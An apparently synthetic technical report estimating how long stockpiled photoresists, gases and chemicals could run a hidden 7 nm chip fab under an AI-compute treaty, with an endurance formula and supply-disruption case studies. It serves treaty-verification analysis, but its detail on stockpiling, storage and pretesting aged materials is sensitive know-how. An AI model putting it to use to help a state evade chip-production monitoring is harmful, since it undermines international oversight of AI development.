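# How long stockpiled materials could sustain an undeclared semiconductor fab

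## What a fab uses up, and how the life of a stockpile is calculated

A semiconductor fab is a factory that builds computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. For as long as it runs, it uses up gases, acids, light-sensitive coatings, polishing fluids, blank wafers and machine parts, many of which come from a few specialist suppliers. Some researchers have proposed monitoring chip production as part of international agreements on AI, because developers train the largest AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. Under such an agreement, a state might promise to limit its chip output or to declare all its fabs. An undeclared fab is one that the state hides from the other parties.

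A hidden fab that kept ordering supplies would leave a trail of invoices and shipments. A state could avoid much of this trail by buying the materials beforehand and running the fab from the stockpile. The cut-off is the last day on which new material reaches the fab, and endurance is the number of months the stockpile keeps the fab running after that. Cheating would hardly be worth the trouble if endurance were three months, but if it were five years, monitoring suppliers would be nearly useless.

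*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that nuclear inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. The paper lists procurement monitoring as one of the methods that can reach beyond declared sites. A stockpile would make this method less effective until the materials ran out.

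### One wafer's route through the fab

*A Hybrid Life Cycle Inventory of Nano-Scale Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues, 2008) reduces chipmaking to three operations: laying down a thin film, printing a pattern over it, and etching the pattern into the film. The fab repeats these, with cleaning and flattening in between, until the wafer carries a complete stack of transistors and wiring.

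Each blank wafer that enters production counts as one wafer start, and the industry measures a fab's size in wafer starts per month. The first machine turns a chemical called a precursor into a thin solid film on the wafer. Silane gas, for example, is a precursor for silicon. A coating machine then spins the wafer to spread photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, evenly over the film.

A lithography machine then exposes the wafer by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern. The light changes the photoresist wherever it lands. Exposure adds nothing to the wafer, but the laser needs fresh gas from time to time and its optical parts wear. A developer, usually a weak solution of tetramethylammonium hydroxide in water, washes away the photoresist that is soluble after exposure. In the etching machine, a plasma of gases containing fluorine, chlorine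 or bromine removes the film where photoresist no longer covers it.

The fab then strips off the remaining photoresist, often with sulphuric acid and hydrogen peroxide. Further cleaning uses ammonia, hydrochloric acid, dilute hydrofluoric acid and large amounts of very pure water. If the etched pattern is a set of trenches for wiring, another deposition step fills them with metal, which leaves the surface uneven. A polishing machine presses the wafer against a pad wet with slurry, a liquid full of fine abrasive particles, until the surface is flat enough for the next layer. At certain points the fab also implants atoms such as arsenic or phosphorus to change how the silicon conducts. All of these machines contain consumable parts, which wear out in normal use and are replaced on a schedule.

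Krishnan and colleagues counted 195 steps in making a 130 nm generation processor with six layers of wiring. Of these, 53 were distinct and the rest were variations on them. For modern chips, *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of the environmental risks of AI, cites a count of over 1,000 steps, about 300 chemicals and more than 50 types of equipment. The cycle time is the time a wafer spends in the fab from start to finish. A reasonable working figure for advanced logic chips, the kind that perform calculations, is three months, or about eleven steps a day at 1,000 steps.

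### The reference fab

Calculating how long a stockpile would last requires a specific fab, so this report assumes one. The reference fab starts 5,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across, and makes 7 nm-class logic chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It is not modeled on any known plant.

The choice of 7 nm reflects what a state under export controls has already achieved. ("7 nm" names a generation of chip technology and no longer matches any dimension on the chip.) *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) reports that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, brought a 7 nm-class process into volume production in 2023. SMIC used foreign-made equipment but no EUV machines. EUV machines would also be hard to conceal, because they are huge and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies them.

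Because it works without EUV, the reference fab should use more gases, cleaning liquids and photoresist per wafer than a plant that makes equivalent chips with EUV. In 2020 imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, explained that fabs can make the same fine patterns in several ways, and that EUV strongly reduces the number of steps. A DUV fab has to build up its finest patterns through two, three or four rounds of printing and etching, or through extra deposition and etching around a coarser pattern. The additional rounds use more gases and cleaning liquids, and often more photoresist.

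At 5,000 wafers a month, the reference fab is small by commercial standards. *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing* (Rolin, 2025) presents imec's model of a high-volume fab, which runs 60,000 wafers a month, as many as the reference fab starts in a year. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* puts the company's shipments for that year at the equivalent of 15 million wafers of the same diameter, so the reference fab's 60,000 would be about 0.4% of TSMC's total.

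The reference fab would still matter for AI. If each wafer yields 30 working AI chips, which is roughly right for large chips of 8 cm² when half of them fail, the fab would make 150,000 a month. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 AI chips, also of the 7 nm class, according to the estimate that Grunewald and Phenicie cite. The number of chips in use has grown a good deal since, and an AI chip needs memory chips that the reference fab does not make. Even so, a stockpile that lasts eighteen months instead of six would let the fab make 1.8 million more AI chips.

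### The endurance formula

For a material that the state buys in a single purchase, the endurance in months is

**E = the smaller of S/(cW) and L − a**

where S is the stock at the cut-off, c the amount that the fab uses per wafer, W the number of wafer starts per month, L the shelf life in months and a the age of the material at the cut-off. The first term tells how long the quantity lasts. The second tells how long the quality lasts. Shelf life has a narrow meaning here: it is the period for which the supplier guarantees the product's specification under stated storage conditions. For a material that does not age, only the first term applies.

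The endurance of the whole fab is the smallest E among the inputs it cannot make or replace, and the input with that value is the limiting material. These inputs exclude some of the largest flows, because a fab purifies its own water and an on-site plant can separate nitrogen from air. Other inputs come from only a few foreign firms. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) named advanced photoresists and photomasks among the inputs that China could then obtain only from the United States and its allies. Whether a fab can make or replace a material therefore depends on the country as well as the chemistry, and can change within a few years.

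In an invented case with two materials, the state holds a 24-month supply of material A, which does not age. It also holds a 12-month supply of material B, but B has a shelf life of 9 months and was already 2 months old at the cut-off.

| | S/(cW) | L − a | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material A | 24 months | no limit | 24 months |
| Material B | 12 months | 9 − 2 = 7 months | 7 months |
| Fab | | | 7 months |

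The fab stops after 7 months, with 17 months' worth of A left and 5 months' worth of B expired. Buying twice as much B would not help, because the second term would still be 7. Running the fab at half speed would not help either. A would last 48 months, but B would still expire after 7, and the fab would have made half as many wafers by then. Only fresher B, B with a longer shelf life or a substitute for B would lengthen the run. If the last delivery had come straight from the supplier on the day of the cut-off, a would be zero and the fab would run for 9 months.

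In practice, a state that buys B in several batches would use the oldest first, so the age of the newest batch would set the outer limit on how long the stock lasts. A fab also flushes pipes, cleans chambers and runs test wafers when it is half idle, so its consumption does not fall quite in proportion to output. Slowing down therefore extends a stock by less than the formula implies.

The largest uncertainty is in L, the printed shelf life, because a material can remain usable after the supplier's guarantee ends. A fab without new deliveries would try requalification, which means testing whether an aged, altered or substitute material still produces good chips. If the material passes, it can be used for longer than L − a. An inspector who wants to know the longest time a hidden fab could run should therefore treat the printed shelf life as a low estimate.

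Endurance also differs from output, because of the three-month cycle time. Suppose the reference fab stops after 7 months, as in the example, and needs B up to the last steps. If it is already running at the cut-off, it finishes 5,000 wafers in each of those months, 35,000 in all, and leaves another 15,000 unfinished on the line. If it starts its first wafer on the day of the cut-off, it finishes none for three months and 20,000 in total. A fab that started empty and had an endurance below three months would finish no wafers.

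### How a stock fails, and what it costs to hold

The formula accounts for materials that run out or go bad. A stockpile can also lack something that the fab turns out to need and that nobody bought, in which case S is zero and so is the endurance. The planners therefore have to foresee every chemical, seal, filter and circuit board, including those that rarely fail. If a fab depends on 300 separate items and the planners have a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance of a complete stock is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At 99.9% per item, it rises to 74%. These odds are somewhat pessimistic, since engineers can often improvise a replacement. Even so, a state would probably do better to stock a fab that it had already run for a year or two than one that existed only on paper, because it could copy the purchasing records.

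A stockpile also needs space and suitable storage conditions. It requires tanks, cylinders and floor space, and toxic or flammable materials must be kept away from everything else. Some products keep their shelf life only within a narrow temperature range or in sealed, very clean containers. The materials that need careful storage are often not the ones that need the most space. For example, a few litres of a delicate liquid may need uninterrupted refrigeration, while a stable acid needs only a very large tank.

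### Total use per wafer

Public figures for c are old. The most useful come from life-cycle studies, which add up everything that goes into a product to estimate its environmental impact. *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (Williams, Ayres and Heller, 2002) contains an itemised list of 1998 data from an anonymous memory-chip maker. The firm used 45.2 g of chemicals and about 445 g of elemental gases per square centimetre of wafer. At those rates, a 300 mm wafer, with an area of 707 cm², would need about 32 kg of chemicals and 315 kg of gases. The table scales the list up to 5,000 wafers.

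| Input (1998, memory chips) | Per cm² | Per 300 mm wafer | Per month at 5,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elemental gases, nearly all nitrogen | 445 g | 315 kg | 1,570 tonnes |
| Acids, bases and slurry | 23.2 g | 16.4 kg | 82 tonnes |
| Developer, solvents and other lithography chemicals | 14.2 g | 10 kg | 50 tonnes |
| Sodium hydroxide for treating waste water | 7.6 g | 5.4 kg | 27 tonnes |
| Etching gases | 0.23 g | 0.16 kg | 0.8 tonnes |
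| Deposition and dopant gases | 0.009 g | 0.007 kg | 33 kg |

Williams and colleagues compared figures for chemical inputs from other sources of the time, which ranged from under 10 g per cm² in a national total for Japan to 610 g per cm² in a United Nations report on a generic 4-inch wafer. They attributed most of the spread to differences in products and dates.

Boyd (2009), in *Life-cycle Assessment of Semiconductors*, extended the accounting to logic chips of the 45 nm generation, which she dated to 2010. Her inventory totals about 335 units of material per 300 mm wafer, of which 253, or about three quarters, are sulphuric acid. The column heading gives the unit as grams, but it must be kilograms, because the inventory has 1.92 units of argon going in and her emissions tables have 1.91 kg coming out. A fab processing 5,000 wafers a month would therefore use nearly 1,700 tonnes of material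 a month.

The two totals per wafer, 347 kg and 335 kg, are similar only by coincidence. Nitrogen makes up most of the older total but very little of the newer one, probably because the anonymous firm counted what entered the whole plant and Boyd counted what enters the process machines. Without the elemental gases, the older list implies 160 tonnes of chemicals a month for the reference fab and the newer one about 1,600. Sulphuric acid accounts for most of the difference, which a change in cleaning methods described by Boyd may partly explain. From about the 180 nm generation, fabs moved some delicate cleaning steps from shared baths to machines that treat one wafer at a time. These machines use more chemicals per wafer and make the chemicals harder to recycle.

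Neither list describes a 7 nm fab. In 2020 imec reported that the latest published mass balances were for the 32 nm generation, and in 2025 Rolin called the available inventories "varied and outdated". Newer generations appear to use more materials, but how much more is less clear. imec calculates that a wafer of the 2 nm generation takes 2.3 times as much ultrapure water as one of the 28 nm generation, mainly because it goes through more cleaning and polishing steps, which also consume chemicals. The range of 160 to 1,600 tonnes of chemicals a month for the reference fab is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the upper end may be too low. A year's supply would weigh roughly 2,000 to 20,000 tonnes. At the upper end, the sulphuric acid alone would require about 8,000 cubic metres of tank space.

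The weight of each material a fab uses is a poor guide to which will run out first. The 1998 list has no separate entry for photoresist. It lists arsine, which supplies arsenic atoms for doping, at about 3 milligrams per 300 mm wafer, so the reference fab would use 15 grams a month.

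## Photoresists: small in volume, short in life

Photoresist makes up very little of the weight of a fab's materials, but commentators on export controls often cite it when arguing that a fab cannot run on a stockpile. The reference fab would need two main kinds. Its finest patterns require resist made for argon fluoride (ArF) lasers, which emit DUV light at 193 nm, while its coarser layers can use resist for krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers, at 248 nm. Most of both comes from Japan. Patel (2021), in *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out*, put the Japanese share of the whole resist market at about 75%.

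### What the bottle contains and how it ages

ArF and KrF resists are chemically amplified, which means that a small amount of light causes many reactions. *Environmental Stability of 193 nm Single Layer Chemically Amplified Resists* (1999) explains that light produces an acid in the resist, and this acid triggers several further reactions during a bake after exposure. The acid is a catalyst, so the reactions do not use it up.

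Most of the finished film is a polymer. Protecting groups on the polymer keep it from dissolving in the developer. A second ingredient, the acid generator, releases acid where light strikes it. During the bake, the acid cuts off nearby protecting groups, and the developer then washes away the exposed areas. A small amount of base, called the quencher, neutralises acid that strays into the unexposed areas. The solvent keeps everything liquid until the resist is on the wafer. For one ArF resist, JSR Micro's *Material Safety Data Sheet* (2009) lists 5–25% polymer and 0.1–3% acid generator. Solvent makes up most of the rest.

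Much of this chemistry also happens slowly in the bottle. Over months, warmth or traces of acid remove some of the protecting groups, and areas that should stay on the wafer begin to dissolve a little. The speed depends on the group. *E-beam application to mask making using new improved KRS resist system* (Bucchignano, Huang and colleagues, 2000), an IBM patent, uses a particular ketal as the protecting group and claims a longer shelf life as one of its advantages. The 1999 paper lists groups that come off easily in the bake among the remedies for another weakness, which is that bases in the air tend to neutralise the acid between exposure and bake. Such groups presumably also come off more easily in storage, so designers may have to trade some shelf life for resistance to airborne bases.

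The acid generator and the quencher change too. The resist becomes more sensitive to light if the generator releases acid as it decomposes or if the quencher degrades, and less sensitive if the generator decomposes without releasing acid. Because sensitivity can drift either way, the fab has to measure it.

Photoresists also age in ways that have little to do with acid. MicroChemicals, a German supplier, notes that particles can form and metal ions can dissolve into a stored product. Losing 1% of the solvent noticeably thickens the liquid, and therefore the film on the wafer, but the company expects that much loss only after the bottle has been opened several hundred times. Its advice is based mostly on an older family of resists that work without chemical amplification. The light-sensitive ingredient in these resists can settle out as particles, and filtering does not restore the resist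 because the ingredient is then missing from the liquid.

Chemical drift in the resist makes lines print at the wrong width, and particles leave gaps in lines or bridges between them. The narrowest lines an ArF machine can print in one exposure are a little under 40 nm wide, so an error of 4 nm is about 10%. Errors also accumulate in a fab without EUV, because several exposures have to fit together to make one layer.

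Many EUV resists are also chemically amplified, but a newer type consists of tiny clusters of metal and oxygen, each surrounded by organic groups called ligands. According to *MOx resist formulation, chemistry, and processing impacts on the power spectral density* (2023), exposure splits off ligands, water attaches to the bare metal sites, and the clusters then join into a solid network. The process therefore needs water, but water is also likely to age the resist. In *Stable Solutions of Monoalkyl Tin Alkoxides and Their Hydrolysis and Condensation Products* (2019), a patent application for tin-based resists, Jiang keeps the solvent's water content within 10% of a chosen value to make the solution more stable.

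The American equipment maker Lam Research has gone further and eliminated the liquid. According to Patel, Lam's dry resist forms on the wafer from a vapour, so there is no bottled resist to expire, and the shelf life of the precursor matters instead. Neither type of resist would help the reference fab, which has no EUV machines.

### What suppliers guarantee

The best public shelf-life figures come from firms that supply small production lines and research laboratories, and mostly concern less advanced products than the reference fab would use. MicroChemicals' *Overview of the possible critical shelf lifes for photoresists* (2021) is a letter to customers, and Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* covers the firm's own resists and those of its manufacturing partners. Comparable lists for ArF resists are hard to find, and public claims about their shelf life come from the press. Asia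 Times quoted a Chinese columnist who writes under the name "Mao Ke", and TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) repeated a figure from Taiwan's Commercial Times.

| Material | Stated life | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resists sold by MicroChemicals | Mostly 12 months; 6 or 9 for seven products | Supplier's letter |
| Resists sold by Kayaku Advanced Materials | Mostly 12 or 13 months; 9 for one series | Supplier's policy |
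| Tin-based EUV resist solutions (Jiang) | At least 42 days; some at least 8 months | Patent application |
| Photoresists in general (Asia Times) | 6 to 12 months | Pseudonymous columnist |
| High-end photoresists (TrendForce) | 3 to 6 months | Newspaper, at second hand |

The figure of three to six months is the weakest in the table. A resist needs a shelf life of about six months just to get from the factory through shipping and incoming checks to the machine, and suppliers specify most commercial resists for longer. The newspaper's figure may describe the life that remains when the bottle arrives. MicroChemicals guarantees only three months at delivery, because its manufacturer makes some products in large batches four or five months apart, and Kayaku Advanced Materials guarantees six months at shipment for its own resists. The difference between total and remaining shelf life matters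 a great deal for a stockpile, because a buyer with an ordinary account may receive resist that has already used up half its life, whereas a large customer could ask for a fresh batch.

The tin figures are minimum periods over which the solutions stayed stable, so they do not show when the solutions would fail. In an early test of a metal-oxide resist kept at room temperature, line widths did not systematically deteriorate over 15 weeks.

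Researchers have published more about resist that is already on a plate. A photomask begins as a blank, a glass plate with a thin opaque film and a coat of resist, on which an electron beam draws the pattern. In *Photomask blank shelf-life study on e-beam chemically amplified resists*, Qian, Chan and colleagues (2002) examined how supplier packaging and storage conditions in a mask factory affected blanks coated with one leading resist. They did the study because chemically amplified resists react to their surroundings much more than older types did.

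Another test measured the effect. The experimenters analysed the vapours given off by various packing materials, then stored coated blanks in the cleanest and the dirtiest for 90 days. At the start, both sets needed a dose of 4.6 microcoulombs per square centimetre to clear the resist. After 90 days, the dose had shifted by 0.4 (about 9%) in the clean packing and by 4.0 (87%) in the dirty packing.

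These results are a poor guide to how long resist lasts in a bottle. The coat on a blank is well under a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and its whole surface is open to the air in the package, so even a trace of a base can neutralise a large share of the acid. In a sealed bottle, nearly all the resist is far from any air, but the solvent lets the ingredients move about and react with each other. The test does suggest that storage conditions can matter more than the date on the label.

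### Could a state stockpile it anyway?

Mao Ke drew the conclusion that a large stockpile of photoresist is unrealistic. Space, at least, is no obstacle. Patel counted more than 70 lithography passes on a leading-edge wafer in 2021, and 80 is a reasonable round number for a 7 nm process that relies on repeated DUV exposures. If each coat takes 2 mL, which is an assumption and the least certain number here, the reference fab uses

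**80 coats × 2 mL × 5,000 wafers = 800 litres a month.**

A two-year supply comes to 19,200 litres, or about 5,100 of the 3.78-litre bottles that suppliers sell to production lines. With packaging, the bottles would fit into one or two large refrigerated shipping containers. At 5 mL a coat, the supply would be 48,000 litres, which is still easy to hide. Each layer may also need a spin-on anti-reflective coating or hard mask. These come in similar bottles, would add to the volume, and have their own expiry dates.

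How long stockpiled resist stays usable then depends on how firm its expiry date is. As MicroChemicals points out, a resist changes steadily both before and after that date. An undemanding process may be able to use it long afterwards, while a very demanding one may need a new exposure dose or development time even before it. Kayaku Advanced Materials offers shelf-life extensions for eligible products, and one of its partners, Qnity, may fill orders with resist past its total shelf life if it decides that an extension is justified.

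Cold storage slows ageing. MicroChemicals recommends 5–10 °C for critical processes and for using resists past their expiry date, unless the manufacturer specifies a lower temperature. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling. By that rule, a resist that keeps for 12 months at 20 °C would keep for about 34 months at 5 °C. The reference fab would probably gain less, because the labelled shelf life of an advanced resist may already assume refrigeration. Even colder storage is possible in principle, but an ingredient might separate from the solvent. The bottles also have to warm up before anyone opens them, or moisture condenses inside.

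Dose correction can compensate for a change in a resist's sensitivity if the whole batch has drifted evenly. If an old resist needs 5% more light, for example, the lithography machine can expose it for slightly longer. Dose correction does not remove particles, however, and it cannot restore contrast between exposed and unexposed areas once too many protecting groups have come off.

More ambitiously, the fab could store the ingredients separately and blend them as needed. The polymer would keep as a dry solid, and the acid generator could not attack it. But the fab would need the recipe, and JSR Micro's sheet marks the polymer, the ester additive and the acid generator as proprietary. It would also need ingredients with almost no metal in them, very fine filters, and people who could make consistent batches. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a leading Japanese resist maker, told the Taipei Times that developing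 a new resist takes up to two years. Even established firms sometimes miss a customer's targets. The Elec, a Korean trade publication, reported that Samsung approached at least four Japanese companies for a second source of one resist used in memory chips, and that none could meet its requirements, particularly for thickness.

In 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist affected wafers of the 12 and 16 nm generations at TSMC's Fab 14B. TSMC (2019) found that the supplier had treated one component of the resist abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the liquid. The company did not detect the fault when the resist arrived, only when the yield of working chips deviated from normal. It expected to lose about US$550 million of revenue that quarter and to recover it in the next by making replacement wafers. Its annual report later recorded a loss of NT$3.4 billion, roughly US$110 million.

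TechPowerUp's *TSMC Revises Financial Outlook, Accounts for January Chemical Contamination and Lost Silicon* (2019) put the number of affected wafers at 10,000 to 30,000. That gave TSMC a bad quarter, but it would be two to six months of production for the reference fab, which could not order replacements for the resist or the ruined wafers. A cautious operator would have to run test wafers with every old batch of resist and buy from several production lots, both of which use up stock.

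A state with its own resist industry might avoid much of this. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, forum user tphuang reposted an announcement by the Chinese company Dinglong that it had started a line for 300 tonnes of KrF and ArF resist a year in March 2026. Two leading fabs had ordered nearly 1,000 gallons. That order would supply the reference fab for almost five months, and the fab would need about 3% of the line's yearly capacity. If such a line could make the right ArF grades from domestic ingredients, fresh resist could reach a hidden fab without crossing a border, and shelf life would hardly matter.

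### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019

In 2019, Japanese export controls alarmed South Korea's chipmakers about their stocks of materials. The political background was a South Korean court's order that Japanese companies compensate people they had forced to work during the Second World War. On 4 July, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimides. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning. Japan supplied some 70% or more of the world's needs for the restricted products according to the Taipei Times, and about 90% according to EY (2019).

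The stoppage was short. Japan approved the first export under the controls, a batch of EUV resist, on 8 August, five weeks after they began (Nam, 2019, *Japan approves chip material export to Seoul*). It gave a second approval less than two weeks later (Gulf Today, 2019, *Japan allows further exports of high tech material to SK market*). Hydrogen fluoride took longer, with a South Korean official confirming the first shipment on 29 August, eight weeks into the controls (Kim, 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*).

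Samsung still had about two months' worth of photoresist in August, according to SamMobile. 蕃新聞's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary, claims that Samsung, SK Hynix and LG exhausted their stocks within three months, but this fits poorly with SamMobile's figure and the dates of the approvals. The reports from the time describe a threat to production and a search for alternatives, but do not mention any production lines stopping.

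The search for other suppliers moved quickly. *Imec jv said to be supplying photoresist to Samsung* (2019) relayed a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Samsung had found resist in Belgium, apparently from a joint venture between imec and the Japanese maker JSR that the controls did not cover. Samsung also approached firms in Taiwan, South Korea and China for hydrogen fluoride. *Samsung explores non-Japanese suppliers of hydrogen fluoride* (2019) reported that testing was expected to take two to three months. The South Korean firm Soulbrain was rushing to finish a new high-purity hydrogen fluoride plant by the end of September, and the government sped up the paperwork. South Korean chipmakers also asked Japanese suppliers to bring forward deliveries of materials that Japan had not restricted, such as silicon wafers and polishing slurries.

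The Korea Post was told that the second approved shipment was six months' worth of supplies for Samsung. SamMobile's *Samsung secures 6 months’ worth of photoresist amid trade restrictions* (2019) added a three-month supply from the first shipment and concluded that Samsung could make chips with EUV for eight or nine months. If the whole second batch arrived at once and Samsung used the first batch before it, the last bottles would have been at least eight months old when opened. Samsung would probably not have ordered this way if it expected its most advanced resist to fail after three months, though the supplier may have delivered in instalments.

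Japan relaxed the resist controls in December 2019, allowing its firms to obtain a licence covering three years of shipments (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). Hydrogen fluoride and the polyimides stayed under the stricter rules. Asia Times dates the end of the remaining restrictions to March 2023. Because relief came before the stocks ran out, the episode doesn't show how long a fab can keep using old resist.

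### Rumours about supply to China, 2025–2026

Around 18 November 2025, posts on Chinese social media claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped sending photoresist to China. Asia Times pointed out that Canon and Nikon do not make photoresist, and that Mitsubishi Chemical makes an ingredient of it. The rumour seemed to come from stock speculators, and shares in one Chinese materials firm rose 46.5% in four trading days. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News, similar posts had lifted Chinese shares when the Netherlands was preparing its curbs on DUV machines.

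The Commercial Times later reported that Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese fabs. Its industry sources, cited by TrendForce, also offered a more ordinary explanation, that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had restricted supplies to smaller customers. In January 2026, China Daily's *China unfazed by Japan’s possible bans* cited sources at SMIC and at Hua Hong, another large Chinese chipmaker, who said that no ban existed. An executive in the resist business said he had heard of no customer whose production had suffered. The speculators had at least as much reason to sound alarmed as China Daily, a state newspaper, had to sound calm.

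The story returned in June 2026. According to Asia Times, an article on the Chinese portal NetEase said that four Japanese makers had stopped taking new orders for ArF and EUV resist, and that imports from Japan had fallen by about 95% to 111.3 tonnes in the first quarter. Neither Tokyo nor the companies confirmed a coordinated halt. The Taiwanese commentary, 蕃新聞, cited Chinese customs data showing 21,100 tonnes of imports from January to May, slightly more than a year earlier. The two figures cannot describe the same trade. The commentary still argued that new ArF orders had fallen almost to zero, and that imports of simpler grades hid the drop in the total. It also said that Japan was applying quieter pressure by taking 90 days, up from 30, to approve the most advanced resists.

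A 90-day delay would barely harm a fab with a good stock but would be serious for one with a few weeks' supply. If the resist sat in a warehouse while officials considered the application, each bottle would also have less shelf life left. There is little public evidence of actual damage. According to Asia Times, the claim that a Shin-Etsu pause in 2021 cut SMIC's efficiency by 20% came from another pseudonymous columnist. The best-documented trade measure of 2026 was one China took against Japan. Fortune (2026) reported that in September China imposed deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical.

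### The solvent shortage of 2026 and the year-long test

The war between the United States and Iran showed that photoresist supply also depends on naphtha, a liquid that refineries make from crude oil. Chemical plants turn naphtha into propylene, then propylene oxide, and then PGME and PGMEA, two common resist solvents. The Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed from early March 2026, which cut naphtha supplies. In April, TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026) reported that Japanese resist makers were warning Samsung and SK Hynix of a shortage, or preparing to. The shortage also threatened thinners, anti-reflective coatings and spin-on hard masks, which use the same solvents.

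Chipmakers held buffers of several weeks to a few months for key materials. One press estimate suggested that these stocks, with some American supplies, could support output for around six months. *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock* (Chen, 2026) reported that by June materials suppliers were rebuilding depleted inventories and trying to recover their higher costs. *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (Chiang, 2026) reported that there was still no direct shortage of semiconductors on 1 July.

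Japanese resist makers could have bought the same solvents in South Korea or China, but their customers would have had to requalify the resists. A supplier that changes an ingredient has to notify its customers, and according to TrendForce, Samsung and SK Hynix then typically need about a year to requalify the product, or longer for their most advanced processes. Requalification is necessary even for a solvent that mostly leaves the wafer before exposure, because a different trace impurity could still cause defects.

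The cycle time accounts for much of that year. A fab can coat a test wafer, print lines on it and measure them within days. It can learn in a few weeks whether the film etches properly and how many particles it leaves. But it has to run wafers through the full three-month cycle to find out whether the finished chips work. If the first run leads to an adjustment and the second confirms it, the two runs take six months, before any long-term reliability tests or a customer's approval.

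A hidden fab could take shortcuts because it has no outside customers to satisfy, it might accept a lower yield, and an old bottle of a familiar resist is a smaller change than a new ingredient. The state could also set some bottles aside a year or two before the cut-off, or keep a few warm to speed up their ageing, so that its engineers would know in advance how the resist drifts and what dose corrects it. This preparation would take a year or two and spoil a number of test wafers.

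Under the endurance formula, resist with a labelled shelf life of 6 to 12 months that is one or two months old at the cut-off would last another 4 to 11 months. If cold storage and requalification doubled the usable life, the range would be 10 to 23 months. The factor of two is a judgement, since public storage tests of bottled ArF resist are lacking, and the true factor for a particular product could be higher or lower. The fab needs several resists at once, so the first to become unusable would set the limit unless the engineers could print its layers with another.

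## Process gases: some keep for decades, others leak away or decompose

A fab's gases age in different ways, unlike photoresists, which all age in roughly the same way. Neon in a sealed cylinder will be unchanged after thirty years, while diborane, which supplies boron for doping, starts to decompose immediately. Helium never decomposes, but suppliers usually ship it as an extremely cold liquid that slowly boils away.

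*High Purity Gases for the Semiconductor Industry* (2015), a guide from the large French gas supplier Air Liquide, gives shelf lives for about 30 gases sold to chipmakers. The figures below come from this guide, except the 60-month shelf lives, which come from a brochure for laboratories (Air Liquide, 2024).

| Group | Supplier's shelf life | Main limit on storage |
|---|---|---|
| Noble gases, compressed | Argon and helium: 60 months | Test date of the cylinder |
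| Stable fluorine compounds | Carbon tetrafluoride: 36 months; nitrogen trifluoride (NF3): 24 to 36 | Cylinder and valve |
| Corrosive gases | Chlorine and hydrogen bromide: 24 months; hydrogen fluoride: 12 | Reaction with moisture and metal |
| Hydrides | Silane, arsine and phosphine: 36 months; disilane: 12; diborane: 6 | Slow decomposition |
| Gases a fab can make itself | Nitrogen: 60 months; hydrogen: 12 or 60 | None while the plant runs |

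### Why a gas has a shelf life at all

Neon, argon, krypton and xenon form almost no compounds, so they do not degrade in a clean, sealed cylinder. However, regulators require periodic pressure tests of the cylinder itself. According to Air Liquide's guide, the interval in Europe is ten years for harmless gases, five for toxic ones and three for most corrosive ones. In America it is generally five years. Testers have to empty the cylinder and remove the valve. A hidden fab could instead keep its cylinders full past the test date, with little risk if they held a dry noble gas.

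Lithography lasers, however, need a mixture that contains a little fluorine as well as neon. Fluorine attacks metal and reacts with traces of water, so the mixture may not keep as well as pure neon. A careful planner would store most of the neon pure and blend it later.

Etching and cleaning gases such as NF3 and carbon tetrafluoride are also stable at room temperature and break apart only in the plasma inside the machine. Chlorine, hydrogen bromide and hydrogen fluoride (one of the three materials in Japan's 2019 controls) are harder to keep pure. Air Liquide's *Guaranteeing shelf life for calibration gases used in emissions measurement equipment* explains that reactive gases can combine with moisture, oxygen and the inner surface of the cylinder. That article concerns very dilute mixtures, in which a small loss matters more. In a cylinder of nearly pure gas, the main danger is that corrosion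 adds metal and particles.

The printed shelf lives are cautious. *What Is the Shelf Life of Electronic Specialty Gases?* (2005) reviewed storage studies and concluded that almost all ultrapure specialty gases last at least two to three years in a well-prepared cylinder. Valves for corrosive gases lasted equally long in tests if operators handled them properly. Two to three years is a minimum, and a stable gas could last much longer. Air Liquide gives one hydrogen product a shelf life of 12 months and another 60 months. Hydrogen does not decompose in either product, so the difference must have another cause, such as the purity the company guarantees, which suggests that shelf life is partly a commercial decision.

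### Diborane and other hydrides

Diborane has the shortest shelf life in Air Liquide's guide. Air Products' *Diborane (B2H6) Storage and Delivery* (2013) describes how its molecules react with each other to form hydrogen and heavier boron compounds. One of these, decaborane, is a solid that travels with the gas and clogs pressure regulators. The remaining gas contains less diborane than labeled, so a machine set to the usual flow puts too little boron into the film.

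Diborane decomposes much faster at higher concentrations. Suppliers have to ship pure diborane in dry ice, or the hydrogen it releases could build up to a dangerous pressure. They therefore usually dilute it to below 5% in hydrogen or nitrogen, and give the mixture a shelf life of 180 days. According to Air Products' model, a 10% mixture can fall out of tolerance within several months at 20 °C, while a more dilute one may stay fairly stable for a year.

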